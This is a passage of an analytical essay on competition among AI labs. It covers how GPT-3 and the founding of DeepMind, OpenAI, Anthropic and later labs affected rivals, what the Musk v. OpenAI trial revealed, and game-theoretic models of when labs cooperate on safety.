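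A third kind of evidence would come from results that a lab kept secret. Cottier believes that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 around October 2019, seven months before it published the paper. No rival announced anything comparable in that time, which fits the view that others needed to see GPT-3 first. But seven months is short for a project of this size, and a lab that had matched GPT-3 privately might not have said so. Several longer periods of secrecy would be more convincing, if it later became known when rivals had reached similar results.

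The evidence above concerns how fast rivals built models, not how carefully they handled them. By Cottier's estimate, DeepMind published its Gopher paper about nine months later than it could have, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Before ChatGPT, GPT-3 seems to have led rivals to spend more, but there is little sign that it led them to test less. The extra spending could still increase risk later, because in models of AI races, the danger generally rises when more teams are close to the lead.

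### The case for showing capabilities early

If labs had kept their results to themselves, the public and governments would have had less time to prepare. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that releasing GPT-2 slowly would give people time to learn to trust what they read a little less. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, says that a staged release leaves time for outside audits, and suggests that a neutral board should decide who gets early access. The Brown University students argued that publishing their copy of GPT-2 would help others prepare for future advances, good or bad, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*.

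Secrecy might also make the eventual shock larger. If OpenAI had hidden GPT-3 until May 2022, better chips would have made a copy much cheaper by then, so more organisations could have followed at once, and governments would have had two fewer years of experience with such models. The difference might have been smaller, though, because other labs would probably have shown something similar in the meantime, and because part of the fall in cost came from methods and tools published since 2020.

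Governments did little with the early warning they got. OpenAI spoke about GPT-2 at venues that included the US Congress, but when Shevlane wrote his thesis, no Western government had yet regulated the publication of AI research. Researchers did most of the preparation. OpenAI gave four research institutions access to GPT-2 to study questions such as how terrorists might misuse it and whether software could detect its text.

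A lab can withhold its training settings and code without weakening its warning, because a government doesn't need them to understand what a model can do. It is much harder to warn the public without also showing rivals that the approach works, which Google and DeepMind hadn't known. A lab could show the system privately to officials and selected researchers, as OpenAI did with the larger versions of GPT-2. This would reveal less to rivals, at least until someone leaked what they had seen, but it would leave the public uninformed and let the lab choose who judges its work.

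## Labs founded for the sake of safety, and their effect on competition

People who feared that advanced AI could be catastrophic helped to found both DeepMind and OpenAI, the labs whose demonstrations most impressed their rivals before ChatGPT. Former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic for similar reasons. Building a technology is an odd response to thinking it dangerous, and the founders' case for doing so rests on four claims:

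1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not the founders do.
2. The outcome depends on who builds it, so a careful lab should be among the first.
3. Safety researchers need to work on the most advanced models.
4. A leading lab can influence its rivals' habits and governments' laws.

The claim that powerful AI is coming anyway could mean that it will arrive eventually, or that it will arrive at about the same time with or without the new lab. The founders' argument depends on the second meaning, because if their lab brings AI forward by five years, everyone has five years less to prepare, even if AI was certain to arrive in the end. Believing the claim can also make it true, since people who think restraint is hopeless won't try to organise it.

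A careful lab improves the outcome only if it stays careful while it competes. In the 2013 model, even a well-meaning leader takes risks when a hostile rival is close behind. The founders must also keep control of the lab after investors have funded it.

Some faults may appear only in the most advanced models. Researchers need access to such a model to study them, but they may not need to own the company that trains it. The claim that a safety-focused lab must build advanced models for its research therefore holds only if other labs won't give outsiders enough access, or if the work can't be done from outside. The claim that such a lab can influence others holds only if rivals copy its safety practices even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and if governments trust advice from a company they might regulate.

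The claims also conflict in practice, because training leading models requires a lot of money, and relying on investors for it may make a lab founded for safety less careful and its advice less trusted.

### DeepMind and the fear of Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg told the blogger Alexander Kruel in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Safety was one of several motives for the founders, who also had large scientific ambitions, though little of their early correspondence is public. They weren't reacting to a particular rival. When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board.

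The sale put DeepMind inside Google, which already had more researchers and computers than anyone else. Musk testified in 2026 that he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). In Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2*, Musk says that Google's co-founder Larry Page dismissed his worries about safety in a quarrel and called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. Musk was recalling a private argument in support of his own lawsuit, but emails from the time confirm that OpenAI's founders were worried about Google.

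### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from court documents and OpenAI's own posts. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He offered no evidence for either claim and didn't ask whether a new lab would change how soon AI was developed. Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth a conversation".

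Altman also had influence in mind. He promised that the project would "aggressively support all regulation", and suggested delaying a planned letter on regulation until the lab was under way, when he could write as someone building the technology.

The founders feared a monopoly at least as much as an accident. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote that the goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one. A year earlier, in a draft answer for the magazine Wired, Brockman had in effect recommended competition, saying that many AIs of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. The 2013 model can't be used to assess this argument because it leaves out what a sole winner might do with its power.

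Sutskever and Brockman's 2017 letter was mainly a complaint about Musk, who wanted initial control of a planned for-profit company. They told him it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. The four had worked together for two years and could not agree on which of them to trust. The advice to let a careful organisation go first is therefore hard to apply, because every founder is likely to think his own lab is the careful one.

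### How OpenAI came to need billions

Before OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". As a non-profit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, according to a company post described by Fortune (2024).

By July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google's research group had about 100,000 graphics chips for training AI. OpenAI had 600. In a memo about the business, he listed four things the lab needed in order to build safe AGI: the best results in the field every year, 5,000 chips as soon as possible, more staff, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". The list didn't include safety research, though the memo wasn't a full research plan. He thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might ultimately be enough.

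On 21 July, the day after China issued its national AI plan, Musk forwarded an article about it and wrote that it was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and outlined a path from non-profit to for-profit company to government project. If DeepMind's AlphaGo influenced the Chinese plan, it also indirectly affected OpenAI, but only slightly, because Musk had already told Brockman a week earlier that the non-profit structure might no longer be right.

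In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, gave Musk an early version of the case against OpenAI. He wrote that if OpenAI couldn't compete with Google but kept publishing its research, it "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy every advance and apply it at a much larger scale. He proposed getting more money for OpenAI by merging it with Tesla. Musk agreed but failed to persuade the others, and he left OpenAI's board in February.

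Brockman answered Musk that month by proposing to expand OpenAI and keep it a non-profit if possible. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, and he said the lab would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". He thought OpenAI's best asset was the moral high ground, partly because governments mistrusted advice from companies. Yet the charter OpenAI drafted that spring also said that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient and that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". That cost more than donors would give, and in March 2019 OpenAI created a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. The change gave up some of the independence that was supposed to make governments listen. OpenAI still says that its structure had to change to attract the necessary capital.

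### Anthropic and the labs after it

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

Anthropic gave a fuller justification in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It expected some of the most serious problems to appear only in systems close to human ability, and thought some safety methods would work only on large models. It also wanted to be able to produce convincing evidence if such models turned out to be dangerous. The company admitted that this research might speed up a dangerous technology, but thought too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the leading ones.

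According to the same document, Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began to offer Claude once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic therefore gave up a chance to be first, but it held its chatbot back for about a year and released it after a competitor had released its own.

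Musk founded xAI in 2023. Punto Informatico's *L'unico esperto AI di Musk al processo avverte sui pericoli dell'AGI* points out that he was launching it when he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would release no product before it had built a safe superintelligence. Its founders hoped this would protect it from commercial pressure. The plan removes one reason to release systems early, but the company still needs investors and has a reason to build superintelligence before others do.

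### What the Musk trial settled

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in February 2024 for what he called stealing a charity. The three-week trial took place in Oakland in the spring of 2026. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

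On the verdict form, jurors first had to decide whether Musk had missed the deadline and, if he had, skip the remaining questions, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary. No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. Musk said he would appeal, but he had not done so when Mondaq reviewed the case some months later, because other parts of it were still open.

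Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft stopped OpenAI's investors from funding competitors and made exclusive deals for technology and computing power. If so, one lab founded for safety would have made it harder for the next to raise money. Judge Gonzalez Rogers doubted the claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments before ruling. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports that she also appointed a retired judge to seek a settlement. A separate antitrust suit by Musk's companies over the use of ChatGPT in iPhones goes to trial in Texas on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). Apple left that case in September after a confidential settlement.

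The trial added private messages and notes to the historical record. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) describes hundreds of pages of them, including Brockman's diaries, as well as texts in which Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying OpenAI together. In a 2018 email, Musk wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis". The name was blacked out in earlier copies but appears in the Tech Emails Files, an online index of the exhibits.

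The most serious testimony about safety came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman told Murati the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked under oath whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no. If she is right, OpenAI's leader tried to bypass a safeguard that a careful lab is supposed to have. But Murati now runs a competing company. The report of her testimony also doesn't give Altman's reason, so we can't conclude from it that competition was the cause.

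Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and Musk's expert witness, said that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big advantage, and that the "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity, AP reports. The judge did not let him testify about the most extreme risks. She had told the lawyers that the trial was not about AI safety, and remarked that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

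### What the new labs added to the race

OpenAI set off a contest over pay before it had published any research. On the day it launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. OpenAI responded by raising the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later, Musk told Brockman to raise them further, or "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

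High salaries may have drawn more people into AI, and they made it more expensive for universities to keep researchers. However, most of the recruits Brockman discussed already worked for large technology companies, so a scientist's move from Google to OpenAI, for example, did not change the number of people working on AI.

The new money that OpenAI attracted is easier to see. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023. In March 2026 OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. It also had $1.15 trillion in long-term infrastructure commitments, more than a hundred times what Sutskever had thought AGI might need. Some of this money would have gone to other AI companies if OpenAI hadn't existed, but OpenAI's founders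 also helped create investors' interest in AI. Brockman told Musk in 2018 that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might happen within ten years, and that these people had a "very large appetite" for investing.

The founders' fear of their rivals made them hurry. Musk wrote in 2016 that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors" and wanted a "high sense of urgency". Emery-Xu and colleagues warn about this mistake, in which a developer takes risks to beat a rival that may barely be competing. A shared concern about safety evidently didn't make the founders of rival labs trust each other. Brockman even believed that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an organisation meant to help companies cooperate, to "steal OpenAI's thunder".

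Each founding also put another team close to the lead, which in most of the race models increases the danger.

But these labs have also produced a large share of the research on making advanced AI safe. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which describes a method for training a system on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. OpenAI later used this method to train language models to follow instructions, which helped turn them into ChatGPT. This safety research therefore gave developers both more control over their models and a much more attractive product to compete over.

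Rivals also copied some of the practices, most visibly Anthropic's safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's grades of July 2026 give some support to the claim about careful builders too. The three best-rated labs, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all had founders who worried about safety, and Meta and the Chinese labs did worse. But xAI was among the worst, even though its founder had warned about AI for years. The reviewers may also favour labs whose concerns resemble their own.

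The effect on policy is the least certain. Governments did little in response to OpenAI's early warnings about GPT-2. Labs can also lobby against rules, and their support for regulation in general is weak evidence of how they will respond to a law that would slow them down.

### Whether the race would have happened anyway

Critics argue that each founding created the competitor that the next founders feared. Google's purchase of DeepMind frightened Musk and Altman into starting OpenAI. Disagreements at OpenAI then led to Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and Musk founded xAI after quarrelling with OpenAI. Punto Informatico describes how OpenAI's need for capital drew it into the race it had meant to avoid. When people leave a lab over safety, the lab may also become less careful, because it loses the staff most likely to object.

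Defenders of the labs reply that the race would have happened without them. Google had the money, the computers and, by Karpathy's 2018 estimate, about a third of all AI research, and other companies would have followed it. They add that careful people who stay out leave the field to people who care less about safety.

The first reply, that a race was inevitable, is hard to reconcile with what the founders feared. In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to Google and DeepMind, without a dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%." If Google was so far ahead, then without OpenAI there might have been no close race for years, only a Google monopoly. The founders can reasonably say that a monopoly would have been worse, but then they are defending the decision to start a race, not showing that it was inevitable. Both arguments can be true only if Google would have led alone for a while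 before others caught up, in which case OpenAI made the race start sooner.

Whether founding a new lab is safer than leaving the field to others depends on how careful the new lab manages to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the new lab the winner causes a disaster with probability 20%. The new lab has a one-in-three chance of winning, but it makes its rivals hurry, which raises their risk to 24%. If its own risk is 10%, the overall risk falls slightly, to about 19.3%. If competition pushes its own risk up to 18%, the overall risk rises to 22%. The overall risk stays at 20% if the new lab's own risk is 12%, so the new lab must be at most half as dangerous as its rivals to avoid making a disaster more likely. Useful safety research would make this easier to achieve, while bringing AI forward by several years would make it harder.

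It is hard to establish how these labs affected competition, because nobody can observe how the past decade would have gone without one of them, and the available witnesses all have an interest in the answer. Fortune (2026) quotes a text from February 2023 in which Altman told Musk, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you." The text is limited evidence that OpenAI's existence depended on one donor, because Altman was trying to placate Musk, who was attacking the company in public. Even if Altman meant it, another group might have started a similar lab a year later.

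The emails come from OpenAI's founders and their associates, so they show what these people thought Google would do but almost nothing about what Google planned. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* suspected that the most sensitive conversations took place by phone. Another disputed that the founders had acted without much thought, saying that Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and had met him in 2015, which would mean they knew the warnings about AI races before joining one.

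Google's budgets and hiring plans from before OpenAI's launch in December 2015 would be better evidence of OpenAI's effect. If Google had already decided to expand DeepMind quickly, OpenAI had less effect than its critics think. DeepMind's operating expenses were about $250 million in 2016, and Karpathy guessed that they had doubled by early 2018. However, that growth followed AlphaGo's victory as well as OpenAI's launch, so the totals alone don't show which mattered more. The closest thing to a measurement is Cottier's rough estimate of how far GPT-3's publication brought rivals' work forward, and it covers only one model.

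Anthropic's effect on its rivals would be easier to judge if it were known whether OpenAI and Google moved any release dates because of Claude, and whether OpenAI cut its safety work after Anthropic's founders left. Safe Superintelligence could provide a cleaner test if it keeps its promise to release nothing before safe superintelligence. Rivals would then have no product to match, so any that still hurried because of the company would be reacting only to the possibility of Sutskever building superintelligence first.

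## Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt: when cooperation between labs is rational

The founders of the rival labs shared a worry about AI, but that did not make them trust one another. Askell and colleagues worked out how much a lab must trust a rival for restraint to be the better choice, which depends on what the lab stands to gain or lose.

### How much trust a lab needs

In their game, two AI companies each decide whether to cooperate on safety or defect. A lab gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

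p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

The left side is the lab's average payoff from cooperating, and the right side is its average payoff from defecting. The same condition can be written as p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b). Here a − c is what the lab gains by being careful alongside a careful rival, and d − b is what it loses by being careful alongside a careless one. If both are positive, the game is a stag hunt, and the lab should cooperate once p is above

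(d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

The trust threshold is how likely a lab must think its rival is to cooperate before cooperating becomes the better choice. If a lab's payoff is 4 when both labs cooperate (a), 0 when only it cooperates (b), 3 when only its rival cooperates (c) and 2 when neither does (d), the threshold is 2/3. A lab that is 60% sure its rival will cooperate can expect 2.4 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting, so it defects. At 70%, it can expect 2.8 from cooperating and 2.7 from defecting, so it cooperates.

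Askell and colleagues derive five factors from the inequality. One is high trust, which means a higher p. The other four each change a payoff, and in this example a one-unit change in any of them lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2.

| Factor | Change | What it could mean for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | a rises from 4 to 5 | Customers buy more AI products when no lab has had a serious accident |
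| Low exposure | b rises from 0 to 1 | A careful lab loses fewer customers to a rival that releases first |
| Low advantage | c falls from 3 to 2 | A careless lab gains less by releasing first |
| Shared downside | d falls from 2 to 1 | Accidents cost both labs more if both are careless |

(A footnote in the 2019 paper has b and c the wrong way round, so that a lab would become more cooperative as cheating paid better. The inequality itself and the paper's main list are correct.)

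If c is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A lab that is certain its rival will cooperate gets 4 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so no amount of trust makes cooperation the better choice. But a fine of 1.5 for every careless lab would lower both c and d, turning the game into a stag hunt with a threshold of 1/2. Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not every change that solves a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma. For example, lowering c by one unit substantially lowers the threshold in the stag hunt above, but in the prisoner's dilemma it only makes c equal to a.

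If two labs in the stag hunt are each only 60% sure the other will cooperate, both defect, confirming each other's doubts. Trust can also reinforce itself, because a lab that shows it trusts its rival more gives the rival a reason to expect cooperation, and so to cooperate. Askell and colleagues therefore think it matters how open labs are about their intentions and what they actually do.

More trust doesn't always help, however. Suppose one lab's safety work is enough to protect both, so that b is 3 while a is 4, c is 5 and d is 2. A lab then does better by cooperating only if it thinks its rival will probably defect, so trusting the rival more makes it more tempting to leave the work to them. Askell and colleagues set such cases aside in their footnotes, but these cases become important when there are more than two labs.

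Labs may also value the outcomes differently. If mutual care is worth 6 to lab A and 1 to lab B, and mutual carelessness is worth 2 to each, lab B prefers mutual carelessness. Lab A could pay lab B 2 to agree to mutual care, which would leave both better off than if both were careless.

### What repetition adds, and what a fast race takes away

Labs release new models repeatedly, so a lab that defects at one release may face a less cooperative rival at the next. Suppose two labs play the prisoner's dilemma with c = 5 at every release, and after each release there is some chance of another. Each lab plans either to always defect or to cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. The table gives a lab's total payoff across all releases.

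| Chance of another release | Both start by cooperating | Only this lab does | Only the rival does | Both always defect | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.3 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 2.7 | No trust is enough |
| 50% | 8 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 67% |
| 80% | 20 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 22% |

When the chance of another release is above one in three, the labs' choice of a plan across releases is a stag hunt, even though each release on its own is still a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues make this point in general terms and conclude that one-round examples probably make cooperation look harder than it is.

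The benefit disappears if the race is nearly over. When AI advances very fast, one release may put a lab so far ahead that its rival can no longer punish it, or cause an accident that ends the competition. Askell and colleagues think that development would then be more like a single round, even without a sudden jump in capability. Cooperation can fail even if the labs aren't sure that the next release will be decisive. In the example, it fails once they put the chance of a further round below a third. Labs therefore have the least incentive to protect a reputation for restraint when they expect the most powerful systems to arrive soon, which is also when restraint matters most.

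In a repeated game, how much a rival responds to a lab's behavior also matters more than how cooperative it is overall. Suppose lab B chooses after seeing what lab A has done, and c is again 5. If lab B would cooperate 90% of the time with a careful lab A but only 10% of the time with a careless one, lab A can expect 3.6 from being careful and 2.3 from being careless. If lab B would cooperate 90% of the time in either case, lab A can still expect 3.6 from being careful but 4.7 from being careless, so a rival that is careful regardless of what others do is easy to exploit.

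Close rivals make all of this harder. When two labs are nearly level, a few weeks saved on testing may decide which one releases first, so c is higher. Raising c from 3 to 3.5 in the original stag hunt raises the threshold from 67% to 80%, and above 4 it makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab also knows that its rival faces the same temptation, so p falls while the threshold rises. (Stafford and colleagues' model of states gives one reason for doubt, since a rival that has caught up may be able to afford to wait.)

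### Half-measures, mistakes and hidden breaches

Askell and colleagues admit that their division into cooperating and defecting is too simple. A real lab can test a model for two weeks or for ten. This range of choices may weaken the argument more than they suggest, because trust alone can't lead to a safer equilibrium in the 2013 model, where teams can choose any level of safety. For labs to be in a stag hunt, there have to be bad consequences when a lab's safety drops below a certain level. For example, rivals might treat that level as the line between keeping an agreement and breaking it, or customers might notice the drop.

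Without a clear line, labs may disagree about whether anyone has broken the agreement. A lab may also defect without meaning to, because it didn't foresee what would happen if it spent very little on safety. A rival can't easily tell whether an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face came from a decision to skimp on safeguards or from an honest mistake, and the two call for different responses. The p in the inequality therefore has to include the rival's competence as well as its good intentions.

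Many breaches also stay hidden. If California's complaint is right, OpenAI kept most of its testing incidents from the public, so other labs could hardly have responded to them.

If labs permanently stop cooperating after any apparent breach, they will eventually punish a lab that did nothing wrong. If each of two careful labs has a 5% chance of looking careless at each release, their cooperation has a 36% chance of surviving ten releases. Askell and colleagues recommend some forgiveness for this reason, citing the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on repeated games. But forgiveness also lets a dishonest lab cheat a little and call it a mistake, so labs that can't see much of one another's work have to choose between punishing accidents and tolerating some cheating.

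### When many labs have to agree

With more than two labs, each has to consider how many of the others will cooperate. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models this for a population of 100 AI researchers working in groups of up to 20. Each researcher can give up part of an endowment to follow an ethical norm. If enough members of the group follow the norm, nobody loses anything more. If too few do, there is some chance that every member, including those who followed the norm, loses part of their endowment. Researchers then tend to copy others who are doing better.

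Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has five members and at least three must follow a norm for the group to succeed. Following it costs a member 10% of their endowment, and if the group fails, members lose an average of 50%. One member's choice matters only if exactly two of the other four follow the norm. If each of the others is 50% likely to follow it, this happens 37.5% of the time, and following the norm saves the member about 19% of their endowment on average, which is more than the 10% it costs. If each of the others is 90% likely to follow it, this happens only 5% of the time, and the member does better by leaving the effort to them. A member gains from following the norm only if the others are each between about 24% and 76% likely to follow it.

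Such a group either gives up on the norm or settles at about three-quarters compliance. LaCroix and Mohseni find the same pattern in many of their simulations, where universal defection and a mixture of cooperators and defectors are both stable. The parameter values determine which of the two the population spends more time near. In other simulations only universal defection is stable, and in rare cases only universal cooperation is.

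LaCroix and Mohseni were most surprised by the effect of group size. In a group of 20 that needs ten members to follow the norm, with the same costs, one member's choice decides the outcome at most 18% of the time. Following the norm then saves 9% of the endowment at best, which is less than it costs. They therefore suggested that agreements should start in small groups, such as single research labs or professional organisations, and spread as others see them succeed. They doubted that a planned UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, meant for 193 member states, would do much more than the 84 sets of AI principles that an earlier survey had counted.

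This advice suits norms that protect the people who follow them. It works less well for catastrophic risks. In the model, a group that cooperates is safe from other groups' failures, but a disaster at a careless lab can harm careful labs too. The relevant group would be all the labs able to cause such a disaster. Fortunately, only a few labs are still at the front, so that group is small anyway.

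A single careless lab might also be enough to cause a catastrophe, in which case all the labs would have to cooperate to prevent it. In the group of five, this would remove the temptation to leave the work to others, because each member's choice would matter whenever the other four cooperated. But each member would need to be at least 67% sure that each of the others would cooperate, instead of 24%, and in a group of ten the figure would be about 84%. LaCroix and Mohseni likewise find that very demanding agreements may have almost no chance of getting started.

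They also warn against combining many proposals in one document, because a lab with an independent 80% chance of accepting each of five rules would have only a 33% chance of accepting all five. They point out that cooperation depends on how much risk people perceive, and suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it. Overstating it seems unwise as a policy, since labs that catch someone exaggerating will take the next warning less seriously. The model also assumes that everyone who agrees to cooperate will do so, which competing labs doubt about one another.

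### How talk of a race can help to start one

A lab acts on the payoffs and probabilities it believes in, so changing its beliefs can change the game it is playing. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of an actual AI race from the dangers of talking about one. It warns that both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and it looks for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration instead. It also acknowledges that talk of a race reflected real changes, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

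The inequality shows how words could do this. A lab in the original stag hunt cooperates if it is 70% sure its rival will cooperate. If a year of speeches about winning the AI race reduces this to 60%, the lab defects, even though the technology and the market haven't changed. Talk of a decisive victory can also raise c by making first place sound more valuable than it is. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world". CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) says that this view had become commonplace in the world's capitals, and argues that the idea of an AI arms race misjudges the risks of AI and adds new ones.

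The effect of calling AI development a race is hard to measure, because leaders who do so usually have other reasons to hurry. Friendlier language can help only if the labs are in a stag hunt.

### Whether racing is even selfishly rational

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that racing may be a mistake even for someone who cares only about their own side. In her version of a classic arms race, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player with more weapons takes the other's 10 units. Each player is better off building, whatever the other does. She then supposes that if anyone builds advanced AI, there is some chance of a disaster in which both players lose their 10 units. Otherwise, the arms race works as before.

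A player that holds back gets 0 if the other also holds back. If the other builds, the player that holds back gets −10, because it loses its 10 units either to the disaster or to the other player. The remaining payoffs depend on the chance of disaster. Grace calculates them for a chance of 50%, and the other rows follow from the same rules.

| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Payoff for building alone | Payoff if both build | Trust needed to hold back |
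|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | −2 | No trust is enough |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | 80% |
| 60% | −3 | −7 | 50% |
| 75% | −6 | −8.5 | 20% |
| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | None |

Below 45%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 45% and 90%, it is a stag hunt, in which a player should build only if it expects the other to. Above 90%, building is a mistake whatever the other player does. Grace compares that situation to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without a treaty because nobody wants to do it. Accurate information would be enough to produce restraint there.

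She says her numbers are made up, and the result is sensitive to them. She reports that the median machine learning researcher in surveys gave a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity. In her game, that estimate would mean a prisoner's dilemma, which she doubts we are in. But if each player lost 100 units in a disaster instead of 10, the boundary between the two games would fall from 45% to about 8%. At a 5% risk the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but at 10% it would be a stag hunt with a threshold of 80%. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much worse extinction is than losing.

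The game also treats building AI as a single decision, but labs decide whether to build each slightly better model in turn. Most new models earn money without causing a catastrophe. A lab could therefore agree with Grace about the final step and still have good selfish reasons to take the next step.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares labs and governments to cities that each drag a huge wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it contains treasure or soldiers. The cities' hurry shows what they believe about the horse, but not that they are right. For the same reason, the fact that labs and governments are visibly racing doesn't refute Grace's argument. If they are wrong about the payoffs, correcting the mistake could end the race without changing the real payoffs.

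Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to an American race for superintelligence. The usual case for such a race assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, partly because they increase the risk of war between great powers. A rival that expects to lose everything has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. People who raise c because they think first place is worth a great deal therefore also have to lower it to account for the chance of war during the race.

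### Labs that think the risk is low

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also assume that both players agree about the danger. They model two countries that can develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace, and find that countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

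Real labs and governments disagree about the risk, and one optimist can be enough to start a race. Suppose that in Grace's original game lab A puts the chance of disaster at 60% and lab B puts it at 10%. Lab B will build regardless of what lab A does. Lab A would have held back if it had been more than 50% sure that lab B would too, but it knows that lab B will build. By its own estimate, lab A gets −10 if it holds back and −7 if it builds too, so it joins a race that it thinks will probably end in disaster. Askell and colleagues describe the same problem using their factors. A less cautious lab thinks it has less to lose by cheating, so cautious labs trust it less and expect more harm if it gets ahead.

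Lab B need not be reckless or badly informed, since experts disagree even about whether speed is dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 paper, warns that rapid development is already leading developers to cut corners. In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states are likely to misjudge one another, and that faster development could make the world more stable. For someone who accepts her argument, mutual restraint may be worse than mutual speed. If so, the obstacle to cooperation is a disagreement about the facts rather than a collective action problem.

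Grace's answer is mainly to persuade the optimists. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would slow things down considerably, though she says she has little evidence for this. She also points out that many countries have avoided cloning or genetically modifying humans without any explicit agreement, even though doing so might have made them more competitive. This shows that valuable technologies don't always get built, but the comparison with AI is limited because countries that gave up human cloning weren't giving up products that already earned billions.

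A cautious lab that fails to persuade its rival may still do better by not racing. In Grace's simple game, a second builder adds no danger. But if each builder carried an independent 75% risk of disaster, a lab that expected its rival to build would get −10 by holding back and about −10.4 by building. If the risk were 60%, the lab would do better by building.

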